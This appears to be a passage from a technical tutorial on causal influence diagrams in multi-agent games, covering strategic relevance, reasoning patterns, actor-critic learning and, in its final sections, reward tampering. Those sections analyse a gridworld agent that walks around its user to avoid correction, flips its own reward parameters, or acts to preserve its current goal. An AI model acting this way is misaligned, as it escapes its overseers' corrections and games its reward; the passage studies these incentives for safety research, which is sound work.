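| Poison → Sick → Doctor → Dead → Alice's reward | Bob's |
| Poison → Patio → Alice's reward | Alice's |
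| Poison → Sick → Doctor → Patio → Alice's reward | Bob's, then Alice's |

Koller and Milch give no payoffs, so these numbers are illustrative. Poison costs Alice 10 and makes the tree sick with probability 0.75. Otherwise the tree stays healthy and survives. A sick tree dies with probability 0.8 if no doctor comes and 0.1 if one does. Alice gains 50 from the patio if the tree dies and loses 10 if it survives, because without the view the patio costs more than it is worth. A living tree is worth 100 to Bob, and the doctor charges 20.

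Suppose first that Bob never calls a doctor. If Alice poisons the tree, it dies with probability $0.75 \times 0.8 = 0.6$. Building then gains her $0.6 \times 50 - 0.4 \times 10 = 26$ on average, or 16 after the cost of the poison. If she leaves the tree alone, her best option is not to build, which earns 0. So she should poison the tree.

If Bob responds optimally, we can work backwards from his decision. Koller and Milch show that he can choose his best rule without knowing either of Alice's, because he sees whether the tree is sick, and the poison can affect the tree only by making it sick. If the tree is sick, calling a doctor earns him $0.9 \times 100 - 20 = 70$ on average, and not calling earns 20. If it is healthy, calling earns 80 and not calling earns 100. He therefore calls a doctor exactly when the tree is sick.

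Alice's patio decision comes next. If the chance that the tree will die is $p$, building is worth $50p - 10(1-p) = 60p - 10$, so she should build only if $p$ is above 1/6. But $p$ is 0.1 if a doctor has come and 0 if not, since the tree must then be healthy. She doesn't build in either case, so poisoning the tree just lowers her payoff by 10.

| | Bob never calls | Bob calls when the tree is sick |
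|---|---|---|
| Chance of death after poison, if no doctor comes | 0.6 | 0 |
| Chance of death after poison, if a doctor comes | does not arise | 0.1 |
| Alice's reward from poisoning | 16 | −10 |
| Alice's reward from leaving the tree alone | 0 | 0 |

The first row shows why Alice needs to know Bob's rule before she can plan the patio. The absence of a doctor is consistent with a dying tree under one rule and proves that the tree is healthy under the other. (Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence between decision rules strategic relevance.)

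Alice's mistake in the first calculation is easy to make. She never sees Bob call a doctor while the tree is healthy, so she might conclude that he never calls one. But if his rule is to call a doctor when the tree is sick, she would see the same behavior until the tree gets sick. To predict the effect of poisoning the tree, she has to hold his rule fixed and let his action change with the tree's health.

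### Threats and equilibria

The solution above is a Nash equilibrium, which means that no player can gain by changing only their own rules. Some Nash equilibria depend on threats that a player wouldn't carry out. Suppose the doctor charges 80 instead of 20. If the tree is sick, Bob now earns 10 by calling and 20 by not calling, so working backwards predicts that he won't call and that Alice will poison the tree. But in another Nash equilibrium, Bob's rule is to call whenever the tree is sick, and Alice leaves the tree alone. This rule doesn't reduce his earnings, because the tree never gets sick.

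Game theorists usually exclude such threats by requiring each rule to be optimal even in situations the players never expect to arise. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) applies this requirement to multi-agent diagrams. Under this requirement, changing only Bob's reward changes what Alice should do. She gains 16 from poisoning the tree if the doctor charges more than 70, and loses 10 if the doctor charges less.

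### Four reasons to care about a decision

Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, identified four kinds of reason a player can have for caring which option it takes. They called these reasoning patterns and associated each with a set of paths in the diagram.

Let player A make the decision $D$, and let $N$ be a later decision by player B. The conditions below come from a search procedure in Antos and Pfeffer (2008), *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, corrected where the printed pseudo-code conflicts with the description of the patterns. For example, the code as printed misses a signal about a coin toss because it searches for a path that begins with an arrow into the coin. A path is effective if every decision on it, except perhaps the one it starts from, takes part in at least one pattern.

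Direct effect requires a directed path from $D$ to A's reward that passes through no other decision. Poisoning the tree has a direct effect on Alice's reward because it costs money and because the tree may die if nobody intervenes. The search procedure doesn't count the path from Poison through Patio, Alice's own later decision, although the informal definition excludes only paths through *another* agent's decision.

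In each of the remaining patterns, A influences B's choice. Each requires a decision-free directed path from $D$ to $N$, so that B can observe some effect of A's choice, and a directed effective path from $N$ to A's reward, so that B's response matters to A. Each also has its own condition that gives B a reason to respond.

In manipulation, B responds because A has changed what B stands to gain. The extra condition is a directed effective path from $D$ to B's reward that doesn't pass through $N$, such as Poison → Sick → Dead → Bob's reward. Alice makes the doctor worth paying for by putting the tree in danger. The condition doesn't require B's response to help A, and in this example it ruins Alice's plan, although the word "manipulation" suggests a scheme that succeeds.

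In signalling, B responds because A's choice carries information. There must be a variable $C$ upstream of $D$ that satisfies two conditions:

- An effective path runs back from $D$ to $C$ and on to B's reward, and it stays open given whatever B observes that isn't downstream of $D$. In other words, B would still like to know about $C$.
- An effective path runs from $C$ to A's reward without passing through $D$, and it stays open given A's other observations that aren't downstream of $C$. This gives A a reason to choose differently for different values of $C$.

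Alice can't signal by poisoning the tree, because she observes nothing beforehand. She does learn something about the tree from Bob's call to the doctor, but her patio doesn't affect his reward, so he has no reason to care what she infers. If the patio spoiled his privacy, the pattern would be present, with Sick as $C$. Bob would then have to consider what Alice would infer from a doctor's visit about her chances of a view.

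Revealing or denying information means controlling how much B finds out, and A doesn't need to know the information. The extra condition is an effective path that leaves $D$ by an outgoing arrow, passes through at least one collider and reaches B's reward, and that stays open given what B observes. Suppose Alice could plant a hedge between Bob's window and the tree. The path would be

$$\text{Hedge} \to \text{What Bob sees} \leftarrow \text{Sick} \to \text{Dead} \to \text{Bob's reward}.$$

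The hedge does nothing to the tree, but it affects whether Bob learns that the tree is sick.

Antos and Pfeffer point out in *Using Reasoning Patterns to Help Humans Solve Complex Games* that A and B can be the same person in this last pattern, which then describes gathering information for oneself, like checking for smoke before deciding whether to call the fire department. Their 2008 paper on identifying the patterns has a subtler example, in which an employer makes two offers to a worker whose diligence is unknown. A very generous first offer might get high effort from any worker, so the employer would learn little. With a moderate offer, the employer risks poor work on the first task but learns more about what to offer for the second.

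### Strategies that ignore irrelevant information

The four patterns are a complete list only if the players use what Pfeffer and Gal call well-distinguishing strategies. A player with such a strategy acts differently after two observations only when the difference between them matters to that player's reward. Bob's rule of calling a doctor only for a sick tree is well-distinguishing, but it wouldn't be if it also depended on something irrelevant to his reward, such as whether the day of the month was odd.

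A decision is called motivated if, for some observation the player might make, two of the options have different expected rewards given the other players' rules. Pfeffer and Gal proved two results:

- If all players use well-distinguishing strategies, every motivated decision takes part in at least one of the four patterns.
- If a pattern is present, there are some probabilities and rewards for which the player does care about the decision.

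As with the single-decision criterion, if no pattern is present, the player has no reason to prefer one option over another, whatever the game's probabilities and payoffs, but the presence of a pattern doesn't guarantee that the player has such a reason. *Reasoning Patterns in Bayesian Games* (Antos and Pfeffer, 2011) extended the completeness result to games in which the players may disagree about what game they are playing.

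The assumption isn't as restrictive as it may sound, because every game has at least one Nash equilibrium in well-distinguishing strategies. But a game can have others too. A card game from Antos and Pfeffer (2008), *Using Reasoning Patterns to Simplify Games*, shows what happens in them. (Their version has a third player, whom the argument doesn't need.)

Player A sees a card that is equally likely to be high, medium or low, and tells player B, truthfully or not, which it is. B then guesses the card and wins 30 if the guess is right. A gets 10 if B guesses high, 5 if B guesses medium and 1 if B guesses low, whatever the card is.

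None of the four patterns applies to A's message:

- Direct effect is absent because the message reaches A's reward only through B's guess.
- Manipulation is absent because the message affects B's reward only through that same guess.
- Signalling is absent because A's reward doesn't depend on the card, except through the message itself.
- Revealing or denying is absent because the message doesn't change how well B can observe anything else.

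With well-distinguishing strategies, A therefore has no reason to make the message depend on the card, and B has no reason to use it. If B guesses at random, A earns $16/3 \approx 5.3$ on average and B earns 10.

Now suppose A always says "high" and B always believes what A says. A earns 10, which is the most A can get. B is right one time in three and again earns 10, and no other rule would earn B more, since the message is always the same. So this is also a Nash equilibrium. The message now matters to A because saying "low" would reduce A's reward from 10 to 1. The completeness result fails here because B's rule distinguishes between messages that carry no information about the card.

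This matters because the equilibrium with a trusting B is better for A and no worse for B. Antos and Pfeffer consider the assumption reasonable for computational agents but say it isn't clear that people ignore irrelevant signals. If a person might simply believe what they are told, an analysis that looks only for the four patterns can miss an incentive to influence that person.

### Finding the patterns

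The definition of an effective path is circular, because whether one decision has a pattern can depend on whether another does. Antos and Pfeffer's algorithm deals with this by assuming at first that every decision matters and then removing those that don't:

1. Mark every decision as effective.
2. Test each decision for the four patterns. If it has none, replace it with a chance node that picks each option equally often, and delete the arrows into it. Repeat until every remaining decision has a pattern.
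3. Delete every nonrequisite information link, using the same test as for a single agent.
4. Go back to step 2, and stop when a complete pass changes nothing.

*Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) studies when removing information links from a game is safe, meaning that every equilibrium of the reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original.

In the card game, step 2 makes A's message random and deletes the arrow from the card to the message. The message no longer carries any information about the card, so step 3 deletes the link from the message to B's guess. This leaves one player guessing a card without any information, and the game tree shrinks from 27 outcomes to 9.

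Antos and Pfeffer argue that deleting arrows never creates a new pattern, so the final diagram doesn't depend on the order of the steps. The running time is at most proportional to $D^2N^2E$, where $D$ is the number of decisions, $N$ the number of nodes and $E$ the number of arrows. Finding a Nash equilibrium is much harder in general, so simplifying the game first adds relatively little computation. Any equilibrium of the simplified game becomes an equilibrium of the original if the players at the removed decisions choose at random. But the simplification can lose equilibria, including the one where B believes A.

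The algorithm can also keep a pattern that is irrelevant given the actual numbers. For instance, if a player who can signal has one option that is always best, other players learn nothing from the choice.

Antos and Pfeffer later turned the patterns into numerical advice for people playing a repeated game. One player could give resources to another, who might or might not share the first player's goal. Players who used the advice scored 37% higher on average than those who had no access to it or chose not to use it. Since some players chose whether to use it, the difference may partly reflect differences between the players themselves.

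### When others know what a player knows

In a game, an observation can change what other players do before anyone makes it. In the tree example, with the doctor charging 20, suppose a hedge now hides the tree from Bob, so he must decide whether to call the doctor without seeing whether the tree is sick. Alice still finds out, before she builds, whether a doctor comes.

If Bob were sure Alice would leave the tree alone, he wouldn't pay for a doctor, and she could gain 16 by poisoning it. If he were sure she would poison it, he would call a doctor and she would lose 10. Neither pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both players randomise. Calling a doctor reduces the chance that a poisoned tree dies from 0.6 to 0.075, which is worth 52.5 to Bob. He is indifferent when Alice poisons with probability $20/52.5 \approx 0.38$. She is indifferent when his chance of *not* calling, multiplied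 by 26, equals the cost of the poison, which means he calls with probability about 0.62.

Bob's expected reward is then about 77, compared with 100 when he can see the tree. Being able to see it is therefore worth about 23 to him, although in that equilibrium Alice never poisons it and all he ever sees is a healthy tree. A calculation that held Alice's rule fixed at "leave it alone" would give the observation a value of zero. Its whole value comes from deterring her. (Alice gains nothing from the hedge, since her expected reward is 0 with or without it.)

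The effect can also go the other way. Suppose Alice gives up on poison and considers offering Bob a fixed price of 50 for the right to cut the tree down and keep the timber. The tree is equally likely to be sound or rotten inside. It is worth 80 to Bob if sound and nothing if rotten. Either way, Alice values it at 20 more than he does, because of the view.

If neither of them knows which it is, Bob values the tree at 40 on average and accepts the offer, for a gain of 10. Alice values it at 60 on average, so she also gains 10 and is willing to make the offer.

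Now suppose Bob tests the tree before he answers, and Alice knows this. He will refuse to sell a sound tree for 50 but will sell a rotten one. If Alice makes the offer, half the time there is no sale and half the time she pays 50 for a tree worth 20, so she loses 15 on average. She therefore makes no offer, and Bob gains nothing.

| | Alice always offers 50 | Alice responds to what Bob knows |
|---|---|---|
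| Bob's gain without the test | 10 | 10 |
| Bob's gain with the test | 25 | 0 |
| Value of the test to Bob | +15 | −10 |

If Alice didn't know about the test, she would still make the offer and the test would be worth 15 to Bob. The test harms him only because she takes it into account.

A single agent can't lose from extra information, because it can always follow the plan it would have used without the information. Bob could also plan to accept the offer whatever the test shows, but once he knew that the tree was sound, he would be better off refusing, and Alice can foresee this. If he could bind himself in advance to accept, he would again gain 10.

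## An actor and its critic: influence through another decision's policy

Bob could respond to the poison because he saw that his tree was sick. One decision can also affect another without the second decider seeing anything, because people and learning programs adjust their rules to what usually happens. Actor-critic learning, a common family of reinforcement learning methods, relies on this. It has two components, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that scores each possible action by estimating the reward it will bring. The actor learns to choose actions with high scores, and the critic learns to make its scores match the rewards that follow.

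Kenton and colleagues draw a one-step version as a game between the two components. The actor chooses an action $A$, and the critic chooses $Q$, a list with one score for each action. The arrows are:

- $A \to S \to R$, because the action affects the state of the world and the state determines the reward
- $A \to Y$ and $Q \to Y$, where $Y = Q(A)$ is the score of the action taken
- $R \to W$ and $Y \to W$, where $W = -(R - Y)^2$ is larger when the score is closer to the reward

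The actor's utility is $Y$ and the critic's is $W$. The path from the action through the reward ends at $W$, so no directed path runs through the reward to $Y$. By the single-decision criterion, the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. Everitt and colleagues point out in their post on incentives that the actor still chooses actions as if it were trying to control the state and get more reward.

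### Swapping the rewards

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, give equations for a version with two actions and two states, both numbered 0 and 1. Let $s_a$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state 1, and let $r_k$ be the probability that state $k$ brings a reward of 1 rather than 0. The expected reward of action $a$ is then

$$p_a = (1 - s_a)\,r_0 + s_a\,r_1.$$

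If the critic scores this action $q$, the critic's expected squared error when the actor takes the action is $(q - p_a)^2 + p_a(1 - p_a)$. The second term comes from chance and doesn't depend on $q$, so the error is smallest when $q = p_a$. The actor takes whichever action has the higher score.

Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2 and action 1 does so with probability 0.9. At first, only state 1 brings a reward. Then we swap the rewards so that only state 0 does.

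| | Scores for actions 0 and 1 | Action taken | Actor's score | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the swap, critic re-learns both scores | 0.8 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| After the swap, critic frozen | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The actor switches to the action that now earns more if both it and the critic keep learning, but not if either is frozen. If the critic is frozen, the actor stays with action 1 however long it learns, because its own objective is still at 0.9. If the actor is frozen instead, the critic lowers its score for action 1 to 0.1, but the actor keeps taking that action.

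### Changing an observation and changing a rule

In the Tree Killer example, Alice's action changed what Bob observed but not his rule. In the actor-critic example, the critic sets its scores without first observing the action, so a single action can't change them. A lasting change in the environment alters the critic's rule and therefore its scores, and the new scores alter the actor's rule.

An agent's own rule can work the same way. Suppose a café owner can salt the icy path outside the café at night, and cares only about how many customers come. People decide where to have breakfast before they see the path. Salting it one night without telling anyone brings in no extra customers, but a habit of salting it does, because people learn that they can walk there safely.

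Kenton and colleagues describe a game with this structure. No directed path leads from the first agent's decision to that agent's reward, but the agent's decision *rule* affects the other agent's rule, which in turn affects the other agent's decision and the first agent's reward. Their method for finding agents assumes that no agent strategises this way, and in this game it misclassifies the first agent's decision as a chance event. They leave open which agents learn to use such influence.

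### Strategic relevance

In Koller and Milch's definition, a decision $D$ strategically relies on another decision $D'$ if some rule for $D$ is optimal given one complete set of rules but not given another that differs only at $D'$. The rule at $D'$ is then strategically relevant to $D$.

The graphical test for whether $D$ relies on $D'$ is s-reachability. $D'$ is s-reachable from $D$ if an imaginary parent added to $D'$ would be d-connected to any of the agent's rewards downstream of $D$, given $D$ and everything observed at $D$. If $D'$ is not s-reachable, $D$ doesn't rely on it under any probabilities and rewards. If it is, $D$ relies on $D'$ in at least one game with the same arrows, though not necessarily in the game being analyzed.

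Another player's rule can still matter after you see that player's action. In one of Koller and Milch's examples, a player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and a second player sees the bet but not the card. The second player can infer from the bet that the card is good if the first player bets only on good cards, but can infer nothing about the card if the first player always bets. In the diagram, observing the bet opens the collider on the path Extra → Bet ← Card → Second player's reward.

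Kenton and colleagues also apply the test to chance and utility nodes. The imaginary parent then represents a change in how the world works. The actor and critic give different results:

| Change in | Path to the actor's utility, given $A$ | Path to the critic's utility, given $Q$ |
|---|---|---|
| How actions affect the state | Extra → $S$ → $R$ → $W$ ← $Y$, blocked at $W$ | Extra → $S$ → $R$ → $W$, open |
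| How the state affects the reward | Extra → $R$ → $W$ ← $Y$, blocked at $W$ | Extra → $R$ → $W$, open |
| The other component's rule | Extra → $Q$ → $Y$, open | Extra → $A$ → $Y$ → $W$, open |

The actor's best choice doesn't depend on the state or the reward when the critic's rule is fixed, although the critic's best scores depend on both.

Koller and Milch draw these dependences as a relevance graph, with an arrow from each decision to every decision it relies on. If the graph has no cycles, the game can be solved one decision at a time, as in the Tree Killer example. The actor and critic rely on each other, so their graph has a cycle, and in general we have to solve for both decision rules together.

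### Diagrams with a node for every rule

An ordinary influence diagram can't show the chain from the rewards to the critic's rule and then to the actor's rule, because it has no nodes for rules. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) introduced mechanised games, which add a second node for every variable. This mechanism node represents how the variable gets its value, through a probability table for a chance node or a decision rule for a decision. Arrows between mechanism nodes show which mechanisms respond to which others. Unlike ordinary arrows, they can form a cycle, since two players may each adapt to the other.

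Kenton and colleagues show how to find these arrows by experiment. We hold every mechanism fixed except two, vary one of them, and see whether the other responds. The actor-critic example gives these results:

| What we vary | What may respond | Result | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which state brings the reward | Critic's scores | They change | Reward mechanism → Critic's rule |
| Critic's scores | Actor's choice | It changes | Critic's rule → Actor's rule |
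| Which state brings the reward | Actor's choice | No change | None |

The last row is the frozen-critic experiment. The reward mechanism affects the actor's rule only through the critic's.

An arrow from a reward to the rule of an earlier decision summarises many rounds of learning, so it doesn't run backwards in time. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a program that repeatedly picks one of several options and observes the reward. The program's rule in the second round depends on its choice and reward in the first. When we merge the rounds into one diagram, that dependence becomes an arrow from the reward mechanism to the decision rule.

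A further experiment identifies what each agent cares about for its own sake. If we make the reward independent of the state, the critic stops responding to changes in how actions affect the state, so it cared about the state only as a means to something else. The actor still responds to changes in how its score is calculated, even if the score no longer affects anything else. The method therefore correctly finds two agents, one with utility $Y$ and the other with utility $W$.

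MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the method includes no definition of what makes a variable a mechanism. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanism nodes, and the method finds an agent in only one version. They avoid the problem by defining goal-directedness in ordinary causal networks, which have no mechanism nodes.

### Interventions before and after the agents choose their policies

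Mechanism nodes also allow a precise distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism, while a post-policy intervention changes only the value of an ordinary variable.

If we swap the rewards permanently and let both components learn, the intervention is pre-policy, and the actor switches to action 0. If we swap them for a single round after training, the intervention is post-policy, and the actor still takes action 1, with an average reward of 0.1 in that round.

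Earlier work on causal models of games assumed that either all agents or none know about an intervention when they choose their rules. The frozen critic fits neither case, because only the actor can adapt to the swap. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where agents know about some interventions but not others when they choose their rules.

### When the single-decision criterion applies

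The actor-critic case comes from an objection to incentive analysis that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised in private correspondence in 2019. He questioned the method because a seemingly reasonable diagram of the system gave the wrong answer. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment, so the only directed path from the critic's decision to its utility is $Q \to Y \to W$. Because neither the state nor the reward is on this path, the critic has no incentive to influence them under the criterion, even though the system as a whole steers both.

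According to Kenton and colleagues, graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no arrow leads into the mechanism of any variable that isn't a decision. Christiano's diagram breaks this condition because it treats the actor as a chance node, but the actor's rule responds to the critic's rule. Treating the critic as a chance node breaks it too, since the critic's scores respond to changes in the rewards.

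Everitt and colleagues use a slightly different condition for the single-decision criterion, which is that no *other* mechanism may adapt to the intervention. The difference matters when the diagram correctly shows two agents. Every mechanism that adapts then belongs to a decision, as the first version requires, but the criterion still doesn't apply, because one agent's rule adapts to changes that affect the other. If the critic is permanently frozen, only the actor adapts to the swap, and the criterion correctly implies that the actor has no incentive to influence the reward.

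The condition isn't unusual. Kenton and colleagues point out that agents choose their decision rules in response to other mechanisms, which violates the assumption in much work on causal modelling that mechanisms are independent of each other. That assumption is often reasonable for physical processes. The way altitude affects temperature, for example, doesn't depend on which altitudes a country has. Kenton and colleagues don't offer an incentive concept for several agents, but say that a useful one should capture the joint influence of the actor and critic on the state and the reward.

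### Causal questions with more than one equilibrium

Koller and Milch designed their diagrams to represent and solve games, not to answer causal questions. Hammond and colleagues require the arrows to represent causes and call the result a causal game. It can be used to answer questions about interventions and about counterfactuals (what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen). Hammond and colleagues also extend strategic relevance to players who choose their rules by some principle other than best response.

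A game can have several equilibria, so a causal question about it has to specify which ones it covers. In at least one Nash equilibrium after the swap, the actor doesn't take action 0, because the critic loses nothing by giving a wrong score to an action the actor never takes. Suppose the critic scores action 0 at 0 and action 1 at 0.1, and the actor always takes action 1. The critic's score for action 1 is correct, and the actor is taking the action with the higher score, so neither gains by changing its own rule.

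This can happen in a real learner. If the critic learns only from the actions taken, its score for action 1 falls from 0.9 towards 0.1 after the swap. Once that score drops below 0.2, the old score for action 0, the actor switches to action 0 and the critic learns that it is worth 0.8. But if the old score for action 0 had been 0.05, the actor would never have switched.

The equations of Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by making the critic's scores correct for both actions. Trembling-hand perfection, a standard refinement of Nash equilibrium that Hammond and colleagues adapt to these diagrams, has the same effect. It requires each rule to remain optimal when the other players occasionally make mistakes. If the actor sometimes takes action 0 by mistake, a wrong score for that action lowers the critic's expected reward.

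Players may also be uncertain about a game's causal structure. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) introduces the causal Bayesian game to represent this uncertainty.

### When two agents behave as one

Kenton and colleagues also drew a simpler diagram without the critic, $A \to S \to R$, with a single agent whose utility is the reward. For this diagram, the single-decision criterion correctly gives an incentive on both the state and the reward. They considered the diagram an accurate but less detailed description of the same system, though they gave no general argument for this view.

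Jørgensen and colleagues prove that merging the two agents' decisions works here, even though neither agent's own utility is the reward. They call a simpler model a valid abstraction of a detailed one if every intervention that both can represent leads to the same behaviour in both. In the simpler model, the agent takes action 1 when $p_1 \geq p_0$. In the detailed model, the critic sets its scores to $p_0$ and $p_1$, and the actor compares them. The two models therefore give the same action for all values of $s_0$, $s_1$, $r_0$ and $r_1$.

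The proof doesn't cover freezing the critic, because the simpler model has no critic. Someone who relied on the simpler model would wrongly expect the actor to switch after the swap.

The result also depends on how the critic reasons about the actor. Jørgensen and colleagues contrast best response, which takes the other agents' rules as given, with first-mover rationality, which accounts for how they will adapt. A first-mover critic would notice that the reward is easier to predict after action 1. With correct scores after the swap, its expected squared error is $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$ if the actor takes action 0 and $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ if it takes action 1. The critic could therefore score action 0 at 0 and action 1 at 0.1. The actor would then stay with action 1, and the pair would no longer act like a single agent that maximises the reward.

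Foresight can also have the opposite effect. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two agents share a reward of 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing otherwise. If each takes the other's rule as given, they can both keep choosing 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always choose 1 for both, as would two agents who each expect the other to adapt.

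Jørgensen and colleagues also tested larger groups in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country's citizens voted on how much it should pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels with a model that treated each country as one agent. When the median vote decided the level, the model's error was 88.6% smaller than the error of a baseline that predicted no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the model's error was 9.3% larger than the baseline's.

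## An agent whose reward function can be changed before it acts again

In actor-critic learning, the actor's rule changes because the critic learns. An agent's rule can also change because someone rewrites its reward function, and the agent's own earlier action may determine whether that happens. Suppose a robot should collect diamonds, but its programmers mistakenly told it to collect rocks, and someone nearby can correct the program. If the robot passes that person, they will correct the program and the robot will pursue diamonds instead of rocks.

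*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses a puzzle of this kind to study when an agent has reason to interfere with its own reward function. The paper distinguishes the intended reward function, which encourages the task the designers want done, from the implemented one, which is usually a computer program that produces the agent's rewards. The designers expect the two to match as long as the agent meets certain conditions, such as leaving the program alone. An agent tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by breaking those conditions.

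### Rocks and diamonds

The puzzle takes place on this grid:

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | Agent | Wall | Goal area | Goal area |
| | User | | | |
| | | Diamond | Rock | |
| Rock parameter | | | | Rock |
| Diamond parameter | | | | |

The agent pushes a rock or a diamond by walking into it from the next cell. It can walk over the user and the two parameter tiles, but not through the wall. At each time step $t$ it receives the reward

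$$R_t = \theta^{\text{diamond}}_t \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \theta^{\text{rock}}_t \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

Each parameter $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. Standing on a parameter tile flips that parameter. Visiting the user sets both to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start both are reversed, so the agent gains reward from rocks and loses it from diamonds. The designers require that the agent doesn't walk around the user and doesn't visit the parameter tiles.

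The layout makes correction easy. The wall blocks the way to the right, so the quickest way down crosses the user's cell. To avoid the user, the agent has to go down the left-hand column, which takes two extra moves.

### Three ways to plan

Write $S_t$ for the state of the grid at time $t$, $\Theta_t$ for the two parameters at that time, and $m$ for the last time step. A standard reinforcement learning agent choosing an action at time $k$ maximises the expected value of

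$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

which is the total reward it will actually receive. Current-reward-function optimisation changes one index:

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The agent now judges every future state by the reward function it has when it chooses. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this while designing Gödel machines, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code.

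The new objective doesn't yet determine what the agent will do, because at time $k+1$ it will choose again using $\Theta_{k+1}$. An agent might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds. An agent can handle this time-inconsistency (TI) in two ways when it plans. What Everitt and colleagues call a TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow its later reward functions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its current function would govern all its later actions.

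The difference is easy to calculate in a reduced version of the puzzle, with one rock, one diamond and an agent that takes only two actions. The first action can change the parameters, and the second brings objects to the goal area. The last three columns give the value each agent assigns to each first action.

| First action | Next parameters (rock, diamond) | Second action brings | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
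|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and the tiles | +1, −1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross the user's cell | −1, +1 | Diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Step on the diamond tile | +1, +1 | Both | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The standard agent prefers to step on the tile. In the full puzzle, it likewise sets both parameters to +1 and then collects everything. It can reach that setting either by flipping the diamond parameter or by passing the user and then flipping the rock parameter.

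The TI-considering agent evaluates outcomes with its initial reward function, which gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. It predicts that it would bring the diamond after a correction, which this function scores as −1. In the full puzzle, it therefore takes the longer route around the user, avoids the tiles and gathers rocks, the opposite of what the designers intended.

The TI-ignoring agent assumes that its second action will bring the rock whatever happens to the parameters, so it assigns 1 to every row. Since it has no preference about the parameters, in the full puzzle it takes the quickest route to the rocks, which crosses the user's cell. The user corrects it on its first move. At the next step its current reward function rewards diamonds, so it makes a new plan and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended.

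### The path through the next action

The standard agent's reason to tamper comes from a decision-free path. With $A_1$ for its first action, the path is

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to R_2.$$

Flipping a parameter changes the reward for whatever is in the goal area, without requiring a later choice. Judging the future by $\Theta_1$ removes this path, because $\Theta_1$ is set before the agent acts.

A longer path remains for the TI-considering agent:

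$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R^1_3.$$

$R^1_3$ is the reward that the first reward function assigns at step 3. If the agent crosses the user's cell ($A_1$), its next reward function rewards diamonds ($\Theta_2$). The agent then pushes the diamond ($A_2$), the diamond reaches the goal area ($S_3$), and the first function assigns that state a reward of −1 ($R^1_3$).

Everitt and colleagues draw this as a multi-agent diagram, with a different player for each action, because each action may serve a different reward function. The robot at step 1 is related to the robot at step 2 as Alice was to Bob. This also fits the pattern Pfeffer and Gal call manipulation, since the first action changes what the later decider stands to gain.

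In the diagram for the TI-ignoring agent, a single player takes every action to maximise reward according to $\Theta_1$ and doesn't observe $\Theta_2$ before taking the second. The diagram therefore has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, and no path connects $\Theta_2$ to the agent's rewards. In the grid, the connection still exists because the real second action follows the new parameters. The agent stays open to correction because it plans using a false prediction of its own behaviour.

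The two agents also compute their actions differently. The TI-considering agent uses backward induction over every state and every possible setting of the parameters. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need to predict its future reward functions. At each step, it searches for the best complete plan under its current reward function and takes the first action of that plan.

### When preservation is the only motive

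The path through $A_2$ shows that a TI-considering agent may have a reason to influence its next reward function, but not what it would want the function to become. Everitt and colleagues show that the only possible motive is to preserve the function if three assumptions hold:

- **Private:** the implemented function doesn't affect the state of the world directly, so there is no arrow from any $\Theta_t$ to a state. It can affect the world only through the agent's actions.
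- **Uninformative:** the function carries no information about how the environment works. Once the agent knows the current state and action, knowing the reward functions so far doesn't help it predict the next state.
- **State-based:** when a function judges step $t$, the result depends only on the state at that step and not on which reward function the agent has by then.

Under the first and third assumptions, every directed path from $\Theta_2$ to the first function's rewards passes through a later action. The second assumption rules out changing $\Theta_2$ to give the later decider better information about the world. The agent can then gain only by changing the objective that guides the later action, and no objective leads to more reward under the first function than the first function itself.

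"Preserve" here requires only that every policy optimal under the next function is also optimal under the present one. Doubling both parameters would count as preservation, because the best actions would stay the same.

Each assumption can fail, and the agent may then have a reason to change its function.

Privacy fails if others can see the function and respond to it. For example, an agent might change its function to convince others that it will cooperate. In the reduced puzzle, suppose another robot brings two more rocks to the goal area whenever it sees that the agent values both rocks and diamonds. Stepping on the diamond tile now leads to three rocks and one diamond, which is worth 2 under the first function. Leaving the parameters unchanged still earns only 1.

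If the reward function is informative, a TI-considering agent might tamper with it to see how the user responds. For example, if the user restores a flipped rock parameter only when the rocks are light enough to push, the agent could flip it to find out whether the rocks are worth the walk. The TI-ignoring agent has no such motive, because it plans as if it would never observe its later reward functions. It is therefore indifferent to changes in its reward function under the other two assumptions alone.

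A function that isn't state-based can reward its own replacement. Suppose the first function also gave a reward of 3 if the diamond parameter was +1 at the end. Stepping on the diamond tile would then be worth $0 + 3 = 3$ under that function, compared with 1 for leaving the tile alone.

### The argument that agents protect their goals

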